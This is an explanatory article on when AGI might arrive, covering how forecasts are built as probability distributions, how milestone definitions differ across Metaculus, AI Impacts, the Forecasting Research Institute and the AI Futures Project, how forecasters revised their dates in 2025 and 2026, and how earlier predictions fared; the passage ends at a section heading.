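# When artificial general intelligence might arrive: why forecasters disagree, and what a delay in continual learning would imply

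## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and, to some degree, about what would count as AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The median forecast among experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 2050.

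Some people give later dates because today's AI models do not learn on the job. A language model keeps the abilities it had at release, whereas an accountant who has spent a year at a firm knows its clients, its habits and her own past mistakes. Hassabis listed this gap among the unsolved problems in April 2026 but still shortened his estimate in October. How much the gap should change a forecast depends partly on what kind of statement the forecast is and what test for AGI it is based on.

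### Timelines as probabilities

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains that people in the field use "timeline" to mean the date when someone expects AGI. That date usually summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each year. For example, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, shows a distribution for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In August 2025 it gave a 25% chance by November 2027, 50% by July 2032 and 75% by December 2041, with a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199. The 50% date is less than five years after the 25% date but more than nine years before the 75% date. AGI timelines tend to be skewed toward later dates in this way because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late.

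A forecaster's median date is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Their most likely date, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. A long tail of late dates usually puts the mode before the median, so a forecaster can say without contradiction that 2029 is the most likely year and that their median is 2036.

Two people can also share a median and agree on little else. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, at the end of 2026:

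| AGI arrives in | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 30% | 3% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 47% |
| 2037–2046 | 15% | 45% |
| After 2046, or never | 35% | 5% |

Ana and Ben both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Ana thinks present methods will either succeed soon or stall for a long time, while Ben expects steady progress. Her probability for the next three years is ten times his. If each spreads the probability evenly within a period, her most likely years are 2027 to 2029, at 10% each, and his are 2030 to 2036, at just under 7% each. A government deciding whether to prepare before 2030 would learn almost nothing from their shared median.

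A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some assumption holds. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will make models that can learn on the job by the end of 2029. She gives AGI by that date a 50% chance if they succeed and a 10% chance if they don't. Her overall forecast is the weighted average, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. If she became convinced that developers wouldn't succeed by then, her forecast would fall from 30% to 10%, even if her other views stayed the same.

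Published forecasts also carry conditions, which headlines often drop. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. Under that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%), and the median falls around 2057. These last two figures are rough because they combine the median answers to two separate questions, but they show that removing the condition makes the forecast later.

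AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, builds its distributions from a few points per person. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chances for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The form of the question made a large difference. People who gave chances reached a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task 34 years ahead, compared with 17 years for people who gave dates. Grace and colleagues did not know which form was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. Because a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, the method cannot represent any chance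 that a milestone is never reached.

### The tests behind the main forecasts

Metaculus runs two AGI questions. The easier one, now headed "weakly general AI", was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its author chose tests that a typical college graduate could easily complete. The harder one requires an AI to do things that only some humans can do. Manifold, a rival forecasting site, copied its terms for *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers using two wordings, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the automated coder as a milestone, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts its date.

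| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One unified system passes a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation; scores 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages; and learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play |
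| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One unified system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to catch it out; answers questions well across many fields; solves programming problems of job-interview difficulty; and, through a robot, assembles a model car |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
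| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
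| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters' predicted dates for the two similar-sounding questions were more than five years apart, according to the page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice charity, argues that the harder question is both too strict and too loose. Its robotics requirement makes it too strict, because robotics lags behind and a system could do remote office work or help with research without controlling a robot. It is also too loose, because it doesn't require a long project or a new scientific idea.

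The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour is stranger. Respondents in 2023 put full automation 69 years later than HLMI, and in the newest round, published in September 2026, the difference was still 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Yet an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question follows questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through real jobs may make people more cautious. Some respondents may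 also have taken "automation" to mean adoption, despite the instructions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models largely drafted under human direction, contains the same mistake. It describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also found that other writers had reported the HLMI figures, which give the earlier of the two dates, far more widely than the figures for full automation.

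The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the year in which more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. This differs slightly from the institute's test, which looks the most exact in the table. A footnote to the published results also gives a stricter version of the target, which is beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The automated coder is much narrower than anything else in the table because it concerns one kind of work at one kind of company. Kokotajlo and colleagues keep the word AGI for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

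Many public predictions have a looser test or none. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity by itself (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to judge whether that prediction was right. AGI already exists under a generous enough definition. In a poll of 103 AI researchers that month, 22% said that it exists (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). The poll asked about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

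Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability exists inside one laboratory, when companies later put it to wide use, and when it eventually shows up in productivity and employment. The table mostly leaves out this distinction. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### How a language model is made and used

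Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on new and usually much smaller sets of data, such as good answers to users' requests, to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes many attempts at problems whose solutions a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. The developer then normally fixes the weights and releases the model. Users'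 sessions don't change the weights, and everyone uses the same ones until the company trains a new version. Whatever the model learns about a task during a session has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, and even with large windows assistants lose track of things in long tasks. Software around the model can save notes for later sessions, but the model has to read them again each time.

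### One system against the tests

A model built this way could code and do mathematics at expert level, converse fluently and know a fair amount about most other subjects, and still never improve at its job, because it would retain nothing it learned at work once a session ended.

The system plausibly counts as an automated coder. The test is whether an AI company would rather give up its human engineers than the system, and a company might well give up the engineers as long as other staff or good documentation preserved the history of the code.

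A system without continual learning would pass the conversation, the pronoun puzzles and the SAT on Metaculus's easier question. The Atari game is less certain. The system has to learn the game by playing, and if the hours of play overflow its context window, it may lose the lessons of the early rooms before it reaches the later ones. The easier question, which has "weakly" in its title, therefore explicitly requires learning from experience, while the harder one does not. The harder question's two-hour conversation fits into one session, its knowledge and programming tests suit the system well, and its model car is mainly a robotics problem. With a capable enough robot, the system could pass every test and still be no better at its work after a year. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user noted that a rigid model, unable to create new abilities for itself, might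 satisfy the criteria.

The imagined system would not reach HLMI, because "every task" includes all physical work and the tasks that people do well only after months with the same client or machine. For the same reasons, it would not achieve full automation of labour. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses AGI to mean the expert-level automation of most non-physical work, including complex projects that last months. The imagined system would probably lose track of such projects.

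The result of the Forecasting Research Institute's test is the hardest to predict. As described, the system fails because it is an expert in only two fields. If its developers extended its expertise to law, accountancy and every other desk job but left its memory as it is, the result would depend on the clause about 90% of tasks. A lawyer at the 90th percentile owes part of her performance to what she has learned about particular clients, judges and colleagues. The system could pass without ever learning on the job, but only if tasks that depend on such knowledge make up at most a tenth of the useful work in every occupation.

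## When different forecasters expect AGI

The earliest current estimate is also one of the newest. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is 23 years later, but it is for a broader milestone.

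The table gives the latest figures from the main groups. It also includes three specialists who expect AGI later than most company leaders do: Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the company Mechanize.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or stated date | When stated | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
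| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | October 2026 | None stated |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | October 2025 | None stated |
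| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2042 | December 2024 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI | 2047 | 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI | 2050 | 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | AGI | About 2055 | 2025 | None stated |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Full automation of labour | 2098 | December 2024 | None |

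Hassabis, Karpathy, Erdil and Besiroglu named a number of years without a probability, so their dates could be medians, modes or something vaguer.

### How the forecasters reached their dates

The AI Impacts surveys have the longest record. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes of opinion. The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest round, according to Portfolio. Most of this shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in the newest round.

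For the newest round, the survey team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied (2,052 people), and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents the year before. A low response rate could bias the results if people with strong views about AGI are more likely to reply, although in the 2023 round most groups responded at similar rates. The team thinks the new sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were 21 months old when the team published them in September 2026. Respondents gave them just as the first models trained to reason at length were appearing, so we can learn little from the 2042 estimate about how researchers have reacted to the last two years.

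The median for full automation of labour has moved much further, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the newest round. These dates depend heavily on the fitted curves. The survey usually asked about dates no more than 50 years ahead, so if someone gave full automation less than a 50% chance by then, their median came from the fitted curve.

The respondents' answers about their own profession are also hard to reconcile with their answers about HLMI, which by definition could do everything an AI researcher does. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. But 80,000 Hours notes that their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job was only 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. The survey therefore implies several dates for AGI, of which the HLMI median is the best known.

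The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). They answered in 2026, so they had seen how much better AI had become at coding. The age of the AI Impacts answers therefore can't be the main reason broad surveys give later dates than the AI Futures Project. The institute's strict test may explain part of the difference.

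According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 2,000 people had answered Metaculus's harder question by February 2026, and their combined forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. By late July, the site's median was October 2032. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project build a mathematical model of AI progress and then adjust its output using their own judgement. In January 2026, Eli Lifland set his median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's. He set his median for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. In November he and his colleagues used several methods, including simple extrapolations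 of recent trends, which put the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought it was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none large enough to change the main conclusion.

Company leaders usually give their dates in interviews and essays, without a probability distribution or a stated method. In early 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, or roughly 2028 to 2030 (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). His latest estimate implies late 2028 to late 2029. The middle of his range has hardly moved, so the wait is shorter mainly because time has passed.

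Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. His company predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which is now weeks away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He wrote this before the events of 2026, and his figure depends on his own, more exact version of what Anthropic meant. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has an internal goal, rather than a forecast, of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

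Several of the later dates come from interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy told him in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and the title of his interview with Erdil and Besiroglu put it 30 years away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't believe that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, faster improvement in these models does not bring AGI much closer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has focused on what recent progress cost, and his estimates gave other people reasons to lengthen their timelines in 2025.

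### The swings of 2025 and 2026

AGI timelines shortened at the start of 2025 because of reasoning models, language models that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's first ones, o1 and o3, solved many problems that earlier systems could not. Their developers had relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly in mathematics and coding, and many people in the industry hoped the gains would carry over to messy tasks. They had some reason to hope so, since earlier fine-tuning had taught models to follow instructions, and that skill had carried over to almost everything users asked of them.

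In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then improves itself very quickly. Most of its writers expected events to move more slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and one of them suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

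By the end of 2025 many of the same people had moved their dates later. Wiblin attributes this partly to RLVR generalising less than people had hoped. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics and coding but did not suddenly become able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timeline, because he had thought that skills from mathematics and coding might carry over to other tasks and produce very rapid gains.

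Cost was another reason. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seems to have come from giving them longer to think, Wiblin says, and a company has to pay for that time whenever someone uses the model. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but going from one minute to a hundred would require more chips than the world has, at least for everyday use. Training the models for longer wasn't an easy alternative either. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

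Impressive AI demonstrations were also changing workplaces less than people had expected. Some blamed the lack of continual learning, on which they saw little progress in 2025. And the original *AI 2027* model did not account for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Correcting this moved its forecast dates one to two years later.

Wiblin isn't confident in his explanation. Companies have repeatedly scaled up one method until its returns shrank and then found another, so shrinking returns from any one method are weak evidence that overall progress will slow.

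Progress sped up while timelines were getting longer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the time horizon of the best models on METR's tasks had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. But he had thought much faster progress was plausible, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by that August, and no such jump had occurred. A forecaster's timeline can therefore lengthen even when progress is good, if the forecaster had expected more.

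Forecasts usually changed by a few years. The Metaculus median for the harder question went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Lifland's median for AI at the level of top experts went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 in November. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked about a dozen named forecasters who used roughly similar definitions. Among them, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates back during 2025, and only Benjamin Todd, who wrote an essay on the case for AGI by 2030, moved his forward.

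The AI Futures Project's January 2026 forecast attracted a lot of press attention. HotNews.ro, drawing on *The Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Some newspapers were still repeating the forecast in October 2026, long after the project had abandoned it. Old dates can also resurface as if they were new. For example, Müller and Bostrom (2025) posted *Future progress in artificial intelligence* online with results from a survey they had carried out in 2012 and 2013.

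By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements showed that time horizons were still growing quickly, and Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to reduce the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. Lowering this requirement would have brought his date closer even if his estimate of the speed of progress had not changed. In FutureSearch's comparison, everyone who revised a forecast between January and April moved it sooner.

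Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They made a much larger change in November, mainly because of one report. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In August, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have such a large effect by November. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo, who had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, now also thought it likely in 2027.

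Other people read the same report more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He also reports that Patel, who had long argued that missing continual learning would delay AGI, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly.

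The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, which it considered proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Later in November, OpenAI published more detailed data and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic may be ahead, or the two companies' measures may differ in ways that aren't visible in the public figures. A forecast that moved by three years because of one partly redacted report could move back if other companies' results look more like OpenAI's.

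Between January and July 2026, the median forecast of Metaculus users moved about a year earlier, but it was still more than a year later than at the start of 2025. Kokotajlo's dates moved further over the same months, becoming earlier by well over a year.

These repeated swings are a reason for doubt. A forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to shorten their timeline should shorten it now, and the FutureSearch comparison admits that the direction of the next revision felt predictable. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November. He thinks many people could have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their own research was speeding up.

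### Why the dates differ

Even without the 2098 figure, the dates in the table run from 2027 to about 2055, a spread of about 28 years. The reasons for this spread overlap, so their separate contributions don't add up to the total.

The effect of question wording is the easiest to measure, because AI Impacts asked different people different forms of the same question. In the 2023 round, respondents asked to give years put HLMI in about 2040, while those asked to give probabilities put it in about 2057. The published figure was 2047. Wording could therefore explain much of the ten-year difference between the latest HLMI median and the Metaculus median, and it probably explains a good part of the 56 years between HLMI and full automation. But it can't explain the AI Futures Project's dates, because even the respondents who gave years put HLMI 13 years later than 2027.

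Definitions probably account for about three to five years in most comparisons. The two Metaculus questions have differed by a little over five years. In January 2026 Lifland put the automated coder in early 2032 and AI at the level of top experts in January 2035, so moving from a narrow milestone to a very broad one added three years to his forecast. The effect would be larger for someone who thought that automating AI research would not quickly lead to automating everything else. A very loose definition can also make the date much earlier. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported in October 2026, 22% of the researchers thought that AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Nearly half of them thought that AGI, under that poll's generous definition, would exist before the end of 2028. The AI Impacts median for HLMI is 14 years later, though the two samples also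 differ.

AGI forecasts from different groups can differ by almost two decades. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, using the definition from Metaculus's harder question. In 2023 Samotsvety, another group of highly successful forecasters, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, so some of the roughly 18-year gap reflects news the earlier group didn't have. Samotsvety's members had also followed AI much more closely. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts and superforecasters differed by only three years when they answered the same question in the same year. Early dates seem to be associated more with a particular interest in AGI than with technical expertise or forecasting skill. The comparison doesn't show whether that interest makes people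 better informed or whether people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to study it.

Incentives are harder to measure. A company leader who promises AGI soon may find it easier to raise money and hire people. 80,000 Hours still takes the leaders' views seriously because they see new systems first, but it guesses that progress will take perhaps a few years longer than they expect. If so, correcting for incentives would move Hassabis's forecast from about 2029 to the early 2030s, which is close to Metaculus's forecast and still well before the dates in the broad surveys. Financial interest can't explain all the early dates, because the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models and wants the companies to slow down, yet its dates are earlier than Hassabis's.

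But its forecasters and METR's researchers belong to a small community with shared assumptions. Mother Jones points out that two of the people who expressed the most alarm in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married to each other. METR takes no money from AI laboratories but has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work there. When five people in this community shorten their timelines in the same week, they may be responding to one another as well as to the evidence. The change should therefore count for less than five independent judgements, though these ties don't make their arguments wrong.

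The largest differences remain even when well-informed forecasters consider roughly the same milestone at about the same time. In the spring of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, while Erdil and Besiroglu put AGI about 30 years away. Their definitions did not match exactly, but allowing five years for that still leaves a gap of more than 20 years. All three followed AI research closely and had thought about forecasting for years. They disagree mostly about the remaining obstacles, and that disagreement could account for two decades or more of the gap.

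People can disagree about those obstacles even when they agree about how quickly AI will improve on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But it also noted that Lifland gives benchmark progress more weight in predicting when HLMI will arrive than the people at Mechanize do. Even if both sides predicted next year's scores correctly, their dates for AGI could still differ by decades.

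The argument over METR's report is similar. Tadepalli thinks that much of the acceleration at Anthropic may come from extra computing power for experiments. He also argues that faster AI research is weak evidence about how long it will take to get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that can do all cognitive work, because data from other fields might be slow to collect and progress there could stall. Lifland and colleagues expect that step to be short, which is why they give AI at the level of top experts a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Much of the dispute would remain even if Anthropic published everything it had removed from the report.

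People also disagree over evidence from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel now argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. The early forecasts are probably wrong if AI research is more like the work in Naam's records, but they could be roughly right, at least about the automation of AI research, if it is more like mathematics.

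Even a forecaster who expects AGI soon can still spread some probability over many later years. Companies have expanded AI quickly by drawing chips, electricity and skilled workers away from other uses. Wiblin argues that if recent growth continues, AI will be using a very large share of all three by about 2032. After that, progress would depend on building new chip factories and power supplies, which takes longer. Someone who accepts this argument should give AGI a relatively high chance of arriving in each of the next few years and a lower chance in each later year. A small change in their view of the near term can therefore move their median date by many years.

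A forecaster can believe that something important is missing and still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews poll, 54 of the 103 researchers thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while only 20 were confident that present methods were enough. Yet 68 thought that AGI would arrive within five years or already existed. So at least 19 expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years, assuming that nobody said AGI already exists but still needs a breakthrough. They differ from someone like Karpathy mainly in how soon they expect the missing piece to be found.

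## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

One way to choose between these forecasters is to look at their earlier predictions. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2032 or 2050, but forecasters have made many shorter-term predictions about test scores, revenue and the use of AI at work, and the dates for some of those have passed. Large panels have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

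### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

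The table compares the panel's forecasts with Todd's. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that AI completes four times out of five.

| Measure | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
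| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for the leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
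| Share of work assisted by AI | Most forecasters 4% by end of 2025; experts 18%, public 10%, by 2030 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |

The FrontierMath forecasts were the least accurate. Experts expected AI to take about five years to score 75%, but it scored well above that in little more than a year. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

Two sources disagree about the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025. Todd gives 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both are far above the experts' forecast of 14%, but a reader noted on the institute's page that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If the 33% score is right, the experts' forecast was too low by about three problems.

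Todd also writes that AI had reached the expected 80% time horizon by April. That is roughly right for the public's forecast of three hours. METR added the record-setting model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, to its chart on 8 May with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, still short of the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts. But the Forecasting Research Institute only began collecting these forecasts on 20 April, when the record was an hour and a half. The panel expected the record to slightly more than double by December, and most of that increase happened before the survey closed.

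The forecasts for AI at work look too low partly because the panel was shown a poor estimate, that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024. The researchers who made that estimate later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. People who started from 2% and forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected use to double. If the 5.7% result is comparable with the revised estimate, use rose by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth even though their forecast was too low.

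Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 10% to 20% can take about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a low score can climb quickly.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Record scores don't fall, so AI can beat a forecast for 2030 in 2026, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until 2030. Todd's revenue forecast may still turn out too high, but he could not count it as a miss in October. Early scoring can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it means his overall tally may look more one-sided than a final one would.

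Forecasting panels had underestimated AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

An open survey of forecasts for 2025, which probably attracted people who follow AI closely, was much more accurate. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and Epoch AI put the result at 40.7%. Respondents were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks overall, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about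 AI.

Ajeya Cotra has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. In January 2026 she forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too conservative by March, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

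### The pace of *AI 2027*

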